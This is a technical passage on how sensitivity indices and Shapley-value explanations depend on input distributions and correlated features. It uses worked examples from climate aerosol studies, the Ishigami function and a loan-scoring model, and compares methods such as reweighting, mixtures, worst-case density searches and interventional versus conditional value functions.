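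In *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, Shin, Kale and Howland (2026) trained emulators on several hundred runs of a weather model for analyses that would otherwise have needed about 100,000. Reductions in model runs of this size are now common, but an emulator's results are reliable only if it fits the original model well. Yeste and colleagues found that random forests and neural networks reproduced the rankings and relative sizes of the total Sobol' indices for all three of their river models, while a linear emulator explained only 26% of the variation in the most complex model and gave misleading importances for it.

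Yeste and colleagues calculated these importances by permutation. If the inputs are independent and the emulator is exact, an input's permutation importance, measured as the increase in mean squared error, equals twice the output variance times the input's total Sobol' index. Permutation importance in machine learning therefore depends on the input distribution in the same way as the total index.

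### The reference year as a baseline

Carslaw and colleagues attributed 45% of the variance in the forcing to natural emissions and 34% to human ones. The rest came from processes in the atmosphere and from interactions. The large natural share is surprising, because each pair of simulations used the same natural emissions in 1750 and 2000, apart from those from fires. Writing $\theta$ for the 28 parameters, $e$ for a year's human emissions and $R$ for the Earth's net radiation, the forcing is

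$$F(\theta)=R(e_{2000},\theta)-R(e_{1750},\theta).$$

Natural emissions affect the difference between the 1750 and 2000 terms because clouds respond much more strongly to extra particles when the air is clean. If the emissions added the same amount to $R$ in both years, they would cancel out. Carslaw and colleagues compare clean air, with 50 cloud-forming particles per cubic centimetre, to polluted air, with 750. By their formulas, an uncertainty of 15 particles in either direction makes the share of sunlight that a cloud reflects uncertain by about five percentage points in the clean air, but about a tenth of a point in the polluted air. Uncertainty about natural emissions therefore affects the 1750 term far more than the 2000 term.

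The reference year works like a baseline in a feature attribution, because the forcing is calculated by comparing the present atmosphere with a chosen past one. Climate scientists often use 1750 because the air was nearly free of industrial pollution then, but some use 1850 or later. Carslaw and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference years, using only June to save computing time. Human emissions accounted for 38% of the variance with 1750 as the reference and 46% with 1850.

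Part of that increase may come from the 1850 runs' use of a different emissions inventory. A cleaner comparison uses the newer inventory throughout, keeps 1850 as the baseline, and moves the end year from 2000 to 1980. This barely changed the human share, from 46% to 47%, even though human emissions changed far more between 1980 and 2000 than between 1750 and 1850. The result was much more sensitive to the baseline than to the year being explained.

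Carslaw and colleagues also say that the shares depend on the ranges they sampled. They considered their range for human sulphur dioxide emissions wide compared with recent inventories, so they thought 45% probably understated the natural share. Shin and colleagues point out that a sensitivity analysis needs plausible parameter distributions, which scientists must first learn from observations. Better data may never settle some of the ranges Carslaw and colleagues used, because nobody can now measure what volcanoes and plankton emitted in 1750.

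### A fixed value at the edge of its range

In a more recent aerosol study, *Uncertainty in aerosol effective radiative forcing from anthropogenic and natural aerosol parameters* (2026), Bhatti, Watson-Parris and colleagues tested the effect of giving a range to a number that modellers usually hold fixed. They ran a different climate model 221 times with 23 varying parameters, comparing 2010 with 1850. Their forcing, which includes more effects than that of Carslaw and colleagues, averaged −1.24 watts per square metre, with a 90% range from about −1.6 to −0.9.

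The model normally sets a minimum of 40 cloud droplets per cubic centimetre, which helps keep its energy balance realistic. When Bhatti and colleagues varied this minimum between 1 and 40, the average forcing became 29% stronger and the range widened to between −2.2 and −1.1, so fixing the minimum had hidden a large part of the uncertainty. The average shifted because 40 is the top of the new range, so almost every draw allowed cleaner clouds, which respond more strongly to pollution.

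Bhatti and colleagues attribute about 29% of the uncertainty to natural emissions (with the minimum fixed at 40), well below the 45% that Carslaw and colleagues found earlier. The two studies differ in their models, ranges, reference years and definitions of "natural". The 29% includes uncertainty in the size of smoke particles from burning vegetation but not in the amount of smoke, whereas Carslaw and colleagues counted all such burning as natural. Under their definition, the natural share in the newer results rises to about 40%, slightly more than the roughly 38% from fuel burning and other human sulphur emissions. Which group contributes more to the uncertainty therefore depends partly on how the analyst classifies the parameters.

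The list of leading parameters is more stable than their shares. Sulphur dioxide from human activity, dimethyl sulphide and the size of smoke particles were among the top five in both this study and a 2019 study of another climate model. This surprised Bhatti and colleagues because the two models have very different structures.

### Which findings survived

Mostly broad findings held when the distribution changed, such as the top and bottom ranks in DICE and the importance of natural emissions for aerosol forcing. The exact percentages and the order of inputs with similar importance were much less reliable. Climate sensitivity kept its rank because it was far ahead of the other inputs, while the backstop cost lost second place under three of the 19 distributions. A ranking alone does not show how far apart the inputs are, so readers who see only the order cannot judge whether another reasonable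 distribution would change it.

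## Measuring how far a result depends on the input distribution

The simplest check is to list the distributions a competent analyst might defend, compute the Sobol' indices under each, and report the lowest and highest value of every index. Under a test from Borgonovo and colleagues, an input is robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index exceeds every other input's highest. For the Ishigami function under the three distributions used earlier, the first-order index of $x_2$ ranges from 0.44 to 0.84, that of $x_1$ from 0.08 to 0.31, and that of $x_3$ from 0 to 0.26. So $x_2$ passes, but the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_3$ overlap, so the test does not establish which of them ranks second.

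The test is stricter than it needs to be. An input with indices of 0.5 and 0.3 under two distributions fails if another input has 0.4 and 0.2, even though the first input ranks higher under both. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues (2021) define robust first place in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures* as ranking first under every distribution. An analyst can check this by comparing the inputs within each distribution.

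Recomputing everything is expensive. For 19 distributions, the 12,000 runs of the earlier ten-input example become 228,000.

### Reweighting existing runs

An analyst can often reuse the runs she already has. Suppose she drew the inputs from a density $f$ and wants to know what a density $g$ would have given. For any quantity $h$, such as the output or its square,

$$\mathbb{E}_g[h(X)]=\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[h(X)\,\frac{g(X)}{f(X)}\right].$$

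Each old run therefore gets the weight $g/f$. If an income of $90,000 is three times as likely under the new distribution, a run with that income counts three times.

Borgonovo and colleagues took 10,000 runs of the Ishigami function with inputs uniform on $[-\pi,\pi]$ and reweighted them to the standard normal distribution. The reweighted runs gave first-order indices of 0.11, 0.83 and 0.01, close to the exact values of 0.10, 0.84 and 0.

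Reweighting cannot tell us about regions where the old sample has no points. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual conditions for reweighting from an old density $f$ to a new density $g$. The new density must be zero wherever the old one is zero, and $\int g^2/f$ must be finite.

The Ishigami check slightly violates the first condition, because about 0.5% of normal draws have an input outside $[-\pi,\pi]$. This barely affects the first-order indices, but because the missing draws include the largest values of $x_3^4$, the estimated share of the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$ is too low. Even with unlimited runs, it would converge to about 0.037 instead of the correct 0.059. A sample drawn only from $[0,\pi]$ would be worse, because no set of weights could reveal that the average effect of $x_3$ reverses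 when $x_1$ is negative.

Thin coverage is also a problem, because a few runs with very large weights then dominate the averages. As a rule of thumb, $N$ reweighted runs are equivalent to about $N$ divided by $\int g^2/f$ unweighted runs. Going from the uniform to the normal distribution, this integral is about 1.77 for each input, and the integrals of independent inputs multiply. The 10,000 Ishigami runs are equivalent to about 1,800 unweighted runs, and with ten such inputs instead of three, the equivalent would be about 33.

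The direction of reweighting also matters. Reweighting 10,000 normal draws of the three inputs to the uniform distribution would leave the equivalent of about 36 runs, because normal draws rarely reach the ends of the uniform range. An analyst who plans to reweight should therefore draw the original runs from the widest distribution under consideration. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest the same for training an emulator.

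### Mixing several distributions

An analyst who finds some distributions more credible than others can give each one a probability, called a prior, and combine them into a mixture. To draw from the mixture, she picks a distribution according to the prior and then draws all the inputs from it. This gives her a single set of results, but the inputs are usually dependent under the mixture, even if they are independent under every distribution on her list.

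Suppose one expert puts the average applicant's income at $40,000 and debt at $10,000, while another puts them at $60,000 and $30,000. Both use independent normal distributions with standard deviations of $10,000, and the analyst gives the experts equal weight. In the mixture, a high income suggests that the draw came from the second expert's distribution, so the debt is probably high too. Borgonovo and colleagues give the covariance for weights $p_m$ as

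$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=\sum_m p_m\,\mathbb{E}_m[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}_m[X_j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

In thousands of dollars, the covariance is $\tfrac12(40\times10+60\times30)-50\times20=100$, giving a correlation of 0.5. The covariance would be zero if the experts agreed on the average of either input, but the inputs could still be dependent in other ways.

The mixture also changes the indices. The earlier loan score, which adds two points per thousand dollars of income and subtracts three per thousand of debt, has a variance of 1,300 under either expert's distribution, and the indices are again 0.31 for income and 0.69 for debt. Under the mixture, the variance is 1,400. The extra 100 is the variance between the average scores, which are 50 under one expert's distribution and 30 under the other's. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the variance under a mixture is the weighted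 average of the separate variances plus the variance of the average output across distributions. With equal weights on the three Ishigami distributions, the variance of the average output is 1.03 out of 11.44, and it cannot be attributed to any particular input.

When the inputs of a mixture are correlated, the 2021 paper by Borgonovo and colleagues uses a generalised expansion that splits each input's contribution to the variance into a structural part, from its own variation, and a correlative part, from its covariance with the other terms. In the loan example, the structural part is 800 for income and 1,800 for debt, and the correlative part is −600 for each. Adding each input's two parts and dividing by the total variance gives income a share of 0.14 and debt a share of 0.86. The two experts' distributions gave identical indices, but mixing them changed both indices. With correlated inputs,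 an input's share no longer gives the expected reduction in variance from learning its true value.

A logarithmic pool avoids the correlation by multiplying the experts' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result. Here it gives independent inputs with averages of $50,000 and $20,000, and the indices return to 0.31 and 0.69. But the pooled distribution is no wider than either expert's, so it does not reflect their disagreement, and it gives zero probability to any value that either expert rules out.

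### Searching for the density that changes an index most

All these checks depend on the analyst's list of distributions. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, search for a damaging distribution instead, using only the runs that produced the original indices. Their method works as follows:

1. Treat the total index $T_k$ as a function of the joint density $\phi$ of all the inputs. The index is a ratio of averages, and every average depends on $\phi$.
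2. Differentiate it. The derivative gives the approximate change in $T_k$ when a small function $\psi$ is added to $\phi$. It consists of averages with an extra factor $\psi/\phi$, so the analyst can estimate it from the old runs.
3. Divide the input space into boxes $R_1,\dots,R_M$ with a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data on one input at a time to predict the output. Each box must contain at least 50 runs. Where the output varies more, the tree makes smaller boxes.
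4. Find the best direction. Let $d_i$ be the derivative for adding density in box $i$, and $b_i$ the smallest value of $\phi$ in that box. The change that moves the index fastest adds $a_i=\operatorname{sign}(d_i)\,b_i$ throughout the box. The limit $b_i$ keeps the density from becoming negative.
5. Scale the change by a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and reweight the old runs to the new density

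$$\phi_\delta=\frac{\phi+\delta\sum_i a_i\mathbf{1}_{R_i}}{1+\delta\sum_i a_i\operatorname{vol}(R_i)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{R_i}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere.

The derivative is used only to choose the direction, so the analyst needs its sign in each box but not its size. The final index is computed from an actual density, so it is more informative than a theoretical bound that perhaps no distribution reaches.

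A larger $\delta$ makes the weights more uneven and the estimates noisier. Hart and Gremaud try about 60 values and accept only those that keep every index's relative standard error within 1.5 times its original value. They estimate the errors by recomputing the indices on 50 random subsets, each containing half the runs. In a test function with ten uniform inputs, this threshold limited $\delta$ to 0.33. At that value, the density in the favoured boxes is about twice the density in the others, so the test covered only a fairly modest change in the distribution.

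They repeat the search for each input and report two extremes. The largest absolute change is the largest sum of differences $|T_k-\tilde T_k|$, where $\tilde T_k$ is the index under the new density. The largest relative change uses the same sum after dividing each set of indices by its total. For example, when $f=1.5X_1+1.25X_2+X_3$ has normal inputs of equal variance, raising every correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the total indices from 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 to 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07. The absolute change is large, but the relative change is zero because the proportions are the same. Such a change doesn't matter for ranking the inputs, but it does matter to an analyst who drops every input below a fixed cutoff.

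Hart and Gremaud also tested the Lorenz system, three equations that describe atmospheric convection. They gave uniform distributions to its three physical parameters and three starting values. They then used 10,000 samples to study the ratio of two of its variables after one unit of time. Two physical parameters, $\rho$ and $\beta$, had the largest indices, but the sizes of these indices and the relative importance of the two parameters were uncertain. One starting value, $\alpha_3$, had little influence under any of the densities found.

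A second case differed only in the distribution of $\alpha_3$, which was skewed and had very little probability near the top of its range. All the indices then looked robust, including those that had been uncertain before, because of how the tree partitioned the input space. The tree never split on $\alpha_3$, which barely affects the output, so every box covered $\alpha_3$'s whole range, including the end where the density was close to zero. This made the limits $b_i$ tiny, so the search could hardly change the density anywhere.

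To fix this, Hart and Gremaud trained the tree without $\alpha_3$, required four times as many runs in each box, and then cut every box into four at the quantiles of $\alpha_3$. The indices then changed more. They still changed less than in the first case because the new boxes followed the output less closely. A reader who saw the first results for this case without knowing how far the density had moved would have mistaken a very weak test for strong evidence of robustness.

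A companion method, from *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018), avoids these boxes by changing each input's own density separately, usually after dividing its range at quantiles. It makes the largest changes to the inputs whose distributions affect the index most. It keeps the inputs independent, so it cannot show what would happen if they were correlated. Both methods are limited to the range of the original sample. Both also use a derivative at the original density to choose how to change it, so they can miss a different change that would affect the index more.

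### Shifting one input's mean

Engineers who study rare failures often care less about an output's variance than about its probability of crossing a threshold. Lemaître and colleagues measure how this probability changes when one input's mean or variance shifts. Since many densities have the required mean, they choose the one closest to the original $f$ by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old. The solution is

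$$f_\delta(x)=f(x)\,e^{\lambda x-\psi(\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the new mean and $\psi(\lambda)$ makes the density integrate to one. A normal distribution slides along the axis without changing shape, whereas a uniform one piles up towards one end of its range.

They then reweight the old runs to get a new failure probability $P_\delta$ and compare it with the original $P$. The perturbed-law index is $P_\delta/P-1$ if the probability rises and $1-P/P_\delta$ if it falls. An index of 1 means failure has become twice as likely, and an index of −1 means it has become half as likely. *Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) extends the approach from failure probabilities to quantiles of the output.

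For the Ishigami function, Lemaître and colleagues counted an output below −7 as a failure, which occurred in 614 of 100,000 runs. The first-order Sobol' indices of failure were all below 0.07 and the total indices were all between 0.68 and 0.93, so the inputs clearly interacted, but no input stood out. Shifting the input means showed the direction of each effect. Raising the mean of $x_1$ made failure rarer, while moving the mean of $x_3$ from 0 to 3 made it about 11 times as likely. The shift in $x_3$ is extreme, because its range ends at 3.14 and half of the shifted distribution's probability lies within 0.1 of that limit.

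Comparing inputs is difficult because the same shift can be a larger change for one distribution than for another. A uniform input's mean can never move by more than 1.73 times its standard deviation, while a normal input's mean can move any distance. Lemaître and colleagues measured shifts in standard deviations for a model of a river overflowing a dyke, but did not consider the problem solved. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) reports that the same shift can produce very different Kullback–Leibler divergences for different distributions, and uses the Fisher distance instead to set the size of each change.

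The river model also shows that such an index may rest on very little data. Only about 86 of the 100,000 runs produced a flood, and every reweighted flood probability came from those 86. They were enough to separate river flow and riverbed smoothness from the two other inputs, but not to separate those two from each other.

### Applying the shifts to machine-learning models

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection*, apply the same idea to a dataset. They reweight its rows so that one feature's mean moves up or down, and record how the model's predictions change. In one example, a model uses 14 features to predict which of 32,000 people have high incomes. They give each feature 21 different means and plot the share of people predicted to have high incomes, and the curve for years of education stands out from the others.

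Because every row describes a real person, this method creates no off-manifold inputs. The true incomes are also known, so Bachoc and colleagues could plot the model's error rate at each shift. But giving more weight to educated people also gives more weight to the jobs and working hours that go with education, so the curve does not isolate how the model uses education itself.

Reweighting cannot add a value missing from the dataset. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that changes the values instead. The analyst sets new quantiles for a feature, and the method finds the closest distribution to the original that satisfies them, as measured by the squared 2-Wasserstein distance (the average squared distance the values move). Each row then receives the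 value at its old rank in the new distribution. If the feature is income, for example, the highest earner remains the highest earner. Rank correlations between features therefore do not change.

Minimizing how far the data move, with no other requirement, gives odd results. If an economist perturbs a wage distribution to lower its median from $2,000 to $1,800, everyone between those wages moves to exactly $1,800, leaving no one between $1,800 and $2,000. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore usually require a smooth, increasing quantile function, which they build from polynomials.

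One test used a neural network that predicts whether sound waves will put out a fire, trained on data from 15,390 experiments. The researchers moved the 80th percentile of airflow from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5. The features' Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the predictions among them, stayed stable, but some individual predictions near 12 metres per second changed after only a small shift. The stable Shapley effects are useful evidence about strong airflow, but the test held airflow's distribution fixed between the 10th and 60th percentiles and shifted no other feature. Nobody had run experiments at the altered values, so the researchers could not check the new predictions.

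Il Idrissi and colleagues widened the range of the riverbed coefficient in their river model from 20–50 to 5–65 and made smaller changes to three other inputs. The coefficient became more important, while the importance of river flow and of the downstream water level fell until those two were nearly equal. The ranking did not change, but they judged the analysis not robust.

### Costs and blind spots

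| Method | New model runs | What the analyst must choose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing under a list | A full set for each distribution | The distributions | Any distribution not on the list |
| Reweighting to a list | None | The distributions | Effects where the original sample has few or no points |
| Mixture | None if the old runs cover it | The distributions and their weights | Disagreement that averages out |
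| Worst-case search, joint density | None | The original density and an accuracy threshold | Wider ranges, large changes and regions the boxes handle badly |
| Worst-case search, separate densities | None | The same, with independent inputs | Correlations and wider ranges |
| Perturbed-law indices | None | The mean or variance to shift, and how far | Joint changes and values outside the sample |
| Quantile shifts | A new set for each shift | The quantiles and their new values | Changes in the dependence between inputs |

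Reweighting is useful for a climate model mainly because it saves runs. This matters much less for a credit model that can score a million applicants in minutes, where the better reason to reweight is that every row still describes a real applicant. To study applicants unlike any in the data, an analyst must create new inputs and then decide whether the model's outputs for them are meaningful.

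## Shapley values when inputs are correlated

Most explanation methods in machine learning create new inputs. When features are correlated, an analyst has to decide whether the replacement values should fit the values the method keeps. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2019.

### Four value functions

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $X$ a random input from the data, $S$ the features the method keeps, and $\bar S$ the absent features. The usual value functions differ only in where the values for $\bar S$ come from.

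| Value function | $v(S)$ | Source of the absent values |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$ | One fixed input $b$ |
| Interventional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$ | One random row of the background data |
| Product of marginals | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,\,X'_{\bar S})]$ | A separate random row for each absent feature |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | Rows that match $x$ on the kept features |

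Conditional draws preserve the correlations among the absent features and between the absent and kept features. Interventional draws preserve only the correlations among the absent features, and draws from the product of marginals preserve neither. An analyst can also compute interventional Shapley values by using each background row in turn as the single baseline and averaging the results.

If the features are independent, the last three value functions agree. In a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, the interventional function and the product of marginals agree even when the features are correlated, because only the average $\mu_i$ of each absent feature affects their values. Both give feature $i$ the attribution $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, as does a single baseline at the average input.

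In nonlinear models, Shapley values can depend on whether the values for absent features are drawn together from one row of the data or separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the model $f=x_1x_2$ with two features that are either both 0 or both 1, each half the time. The average output is 0.5 when both values come from the same row but 0.25 when they are drawn separately, because half of the separately drawn pairs mix a 0 with a 1, which never happens in the data. For the input (1, 1), each feature therefore gets an attribution of 0.25 with whole rows and 0.375 with separate draws.

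Papers use different names for these value functions. Chen and colleagues (2022) call the interventional one "marginal", Sundararajan and Najmi call it "random baseline", and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "off-manifold" in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. The conditional one is also called "observational", "conditional expectations" and "on-manifold". "SHAP" can mean either, since Lundberg and Lee's definition is conditional but KernelSHAP is interventional.

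Some papers swap the labels "interventional" and "observational". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas and colleagues as interventional and Sundararajan and Najmi as observational. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) lists them the other way round, which matches what the two groups argue. It is safer to check a paper's formula than its terminology.

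### An input the model ignores

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income, $x_1$, alone, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, but the application form also records monthly spending, $x_2$. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.95. One applicant is well above average on both, at $(2, 2)$.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Income | Spending |
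|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The disagreement comes entirely from $v(\{2\})$, the expected score when only spending is available. Applicants with spending of 2 have an average income of $0.95\times2=1.9$, so with conditional draws, adding spending first raises the expected score by 1.9, and then adding income raises it by only 0.1. Adding income first raises it by 2, and then adding spending doesn't change it. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives 1.05 for income and 0.95 for spending.

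The input that the model ignores can even get the larger attribution. The conditional attributions are $x_1-0.475x_2$ for income and $0.475x_2$ for spending. For an applicant with income 1.5 and spending 2, income gets 0.55 and spending gets 0.95. Half of the applicants who spend 2 earn less than 1.9, and spending gets the larger attribution for practically all of them.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) build effect functions like those of Hoeffding and Sobol′, but from conditional expectations. Each effect is split equally among the features it involves, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. At (2, 2) the effects are 2 for income, 1.9 for spending and −1.9 for the pair. The model has no interaction, so the −1.9 only corrects for counting the same information twice. They call this redundancy, as opposed to synergy, where features work together, and prove that the two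 cannot be distinguished from Shapley values.

Software described as handling correlated features may still assign spending a Shapley value of zero. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that one version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, estimates conditional expectations from the training cases that reach each branch. If no branch uses spending, the trees contain no information about how spending relates to income, so the algorithm cannot give spending any credit.

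### Dividing the variance instead

Sensitivity analysts face the same problem when they divide output variance among correlated inputs. In the loan example, the formulas for Sobol' indices give first-order indices of 1 for income and 0.90 for spending, because spending alone predicts 90% of the variance in scores. The total indices are 0.10 for income and 0 for spending. The first-order indices sum to 1.90 and the total indices to 0.10, so neither set divides up the variance.

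Shapley effects do divide it. They use the ordinary Shapley formula with

$$v(S)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

the share of variance that the inputs in $S$ explain together. In the example, $v$ is 0 for no inputs, 1 for income, $0.95^2=0.9025$ for spending and 1 for both, so the effects are

$$\mathrm{Sh}_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9025)=0.549,$$

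$$\mathrm{Sh}_2=\tfrac12(0.9025-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.451.$$

The effects are never negative and always sum to 1, but 45% of the variance now goes to an input the model never uses.

Art Owen proposed dividing variance this way in 2014. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes his work as assuming independent features and cites Song and colleagues' 2016 paper for dependent ones. With independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction that involves it. For the Ishigami function under its usual distribution, this gives 0.436 for $x_1$, 0.442 for $x_2$ and 0.122 for $x_3$. $x_2$ narrowly ranks first, although $x_1$ has the largest total index.

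*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) reports Iooss and Prieur's argument that, when inputs are correlated, an input with a Shapley effect near zero contributes almost nothing, whether through interactions or through correlation, so an analyst can hold it constant. Iooss and Prieur also observed that a large effect does not show that the model uses the input. The standard illustration is the model above, where an unused input with correlation $\rho$ gets an effect of $\rho^2/2$. Sensitivity analysts call this "Shapley's joke".

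Herin and colleagues remove the unwanted credit with proportional marginal effects. They replace $v(S)$ with the group's total index $w(S)$, the share of variance left when all the inputs outside $S$ are known. Song and colleagues had shown that this substitution leaves Shapley effects unchanged, so by itself it would not help. Herin and colleagues therefore also share the variance in proportion to what each input contributes instead of equally. For two inputs, the result is

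$$\mathrm{PME}_i=\frac{w(\{i\})}{w(\{1\})+w(\{2\})}\,w(\{1,2\}).$$

In the loan example, $w$ is 0.0975 for income, 0 for spending and 1 for both, so proportional sharing gives income 1 and spending 0. This result also depends on using $w$, since proportional sharing with the original $v$ would give income 0.53 and spending 0.47.

The two measures also differ when the model uses both inputs. If the score were $3x_1+x_2$, the Shapley effects would be 0.52 and 0.48, nearly equal despite the unequal coefficients, while the proportional marginal effects would be 0.9 and 0.1. Proportional marginal effects can separate the inputs only if they differ somewhat. If spending were an exact copy of income, both total indices would be zero, and the extended formula that Herin and colleagues derive for such cases would give each input half.

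They suggest computing both measures. If an input has a proportional marginal effect of zero but a positive Shapley effect, the model does not use that input, but the input is correlated with one the model does use.

### Setting a value or learning it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional values on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number that someone types into the model. Raising her real income would probably raise her spending too, but typing in a different income leaves the spending field as it was. The model's output depends causally on the typed numbers, so they ask what happens when someone sets those numbers. In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causality,

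$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the values instead of observing them, and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. The argument holds however income and spending influence each other. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee computed the right quantity but mistook it for an approximation, and they warn researchers against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

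The argument works well for the loan model. Editing the spending field does not change the score, and the interventional attribution of 0 correctly reflects that.

But suppose the bank switches to a model that uses only spending, $f=x_2$. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones, so most applicants would notice little difference. The interventional attributions at (2, 2) change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), whereas the conditional ones change only from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The interventional change matters to an engineer who wants to know which field the software uses, but not to someone who wants to know what kind of applicant gets a high score.

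Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to be close to the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. In the loan example, the conditional value function gives an estimated score of 1.9 for someone who spends 2, while the interventional one gives 0. Over all applicants, the mean squared error of estimating the score from spending is about 0.10 with the conditional function and 1 with the interventional one. The conditional value is clearly the better measure of what each feature reveals about the score.

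Both groups found their own approach more accurate in experiments, but they used different values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. They took $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ as the true attribution, which is the interventional value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the conditional value as the truth, and in a linear model with three normal features they found KernelSHAP less accurate than their own estimates once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These experiments measure how well each program estimates a quantity the researchers had already chosen, so they are not evidence about which quantity to choose.

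Another argument for conditional values is that computing them requires evaluating the model only on plausible inputs. Chen and colleagues (2020) credit Frye and colleagues with the objection that interventional values rely on "impossible data points". In the loan example, the interventional $v(\{2\})$ pairs spending of 2 with incomes from the whole population. The average income, 0, is about six standard deviations below the income expected at that spending. This does no harm here because $f=x_1$ behaves the same way everywhere, but a more flexible model may behave erratically on inputs so unlike its training data.

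### What the axioms settle

Every value function in the table has a Shapley value that satisfies the original axioms, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value does not determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that satisfying the axioms guarantees less than it appears to, because the axioms apply to $v$, while users care about $f$. For example, spending never changes $f$, but under the conditional value function it raises $v$ from 0 to 1.9. The axiom that gives nothing to a feature that never changes $v$ therefore does not apply to spending.

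Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms as requirements on the model. Their Dummy axiom gives zero attribution to any feature that never changes $f$, and conditional Shapley values violate it. This also happens on real data. They trained a linear model on records from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional attributions.

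Conditional Shapley values can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose $f=100x+y$ and the data contain only the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But when $x=1$, the conditional attribution of $y$ is about +16 at $y=0$ and about −8 at $y=1$, because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$ and so predicts a high output. These attributions correctly reflect the association between $y$ and the output in the data, but a reader who takes them as a description of the formula will conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

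Their claim that conditional values also fail linearity is weaker. Linearity requires the attributions for the sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each model. In their example, they explain the models $y^2$ and $x$ using only each model's own feature, then explain the sum using both features. If both features are available in all three explanations, the attributions do add up, because conditional expectations are linear in $f$. The example actually shows that conditional values depend on which features are included in the explanation.

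Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single baseline and prove that it is the only method that meets their full list of requirements. But the proof assumes the baseline has already been chosen. In the loan example, a baseline of (1, 1) satisfies the axioms equally well but gives attributions of (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi see some benefit in being free to choose the baseline. For instance, a bank could set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that the explanation credits only features she can change. Where no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over random baselines, which preserves the Dummy and linearity properties.

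Anyone who accepts the Dummy axiom as a requirement on $f$ has already decided to explain the model's formula. The axioms make that decision explicit but don't independently justify it.

### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and give an example of each.

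For the first, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then reset up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This had to happen because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, which makes a feature's interventional value exactly the change from resetting it. In the income-only model, resetting income lowers the score by 2 and resetting spending does not change it. The experiment illustrates what interventional values mean, but it could hardly have favoured conditional ones.

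The other example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a regression method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

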